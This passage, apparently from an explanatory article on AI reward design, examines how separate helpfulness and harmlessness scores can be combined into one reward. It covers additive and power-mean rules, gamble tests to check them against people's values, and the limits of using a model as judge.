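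Ordinary comparisons, which don't allow the fourth reply, provide even less information, because in this model they depend only on *S*. They still determine the total, which is enough for a developer who just wants to maximize it. Finding out what helpfulness contributes requires asking about helpfulness or varying it deliberately.

The theory can't settle whether attribute utilities add, because it assumes that people choose between answers by adding up the differences in utility on each attribute. Drago and colleagues illustrate the theory with a simulated grid world, not human judgements.

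### Checking a rule against people's values

The experiments with the log-sigmoid and Inada-style rules didn't compare the rewards with utilities elicited from people. Models judged the answers in both, and GPT-4o supplied the weights in *Pragma-VL*. The designer chooses the reference answers, the penalty for a shortfall, the exponent and the limit on harm. A higher win rate with a model as judge doesn't show that these choices match what people value, though they may be sensible.

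The gamble test could check several of these rules at once. If any rule that adds up separate scores correctly described a rater's utilities, the rater would find the two coin tosses equally attractive. Under a power mean with *p* below 1, the rater would usually prefer the toss between the best and worst answers, as the person in Table A does, and would never prefer the toss between the two mixed answers.

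Asking people to choose between a detailed answer and a vague one that are equally harmful would test all the rules that combine separate scores. With weights of zero or more, none of these rules lowers the reward when helpfulness rises, so none can represent someone who prefers the vague answer. A reward model trained on overall judgements doesn't have this restriction. It can learn that detail makes harmful answers worse if raters compare whole answers and the data include enough pairs of harmful ones.

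Developers who want to keep the scores separate could add a product term to the weighted sum, as in the multilinear formula for Table B, and estimate its size from a few gambles on whole answers.
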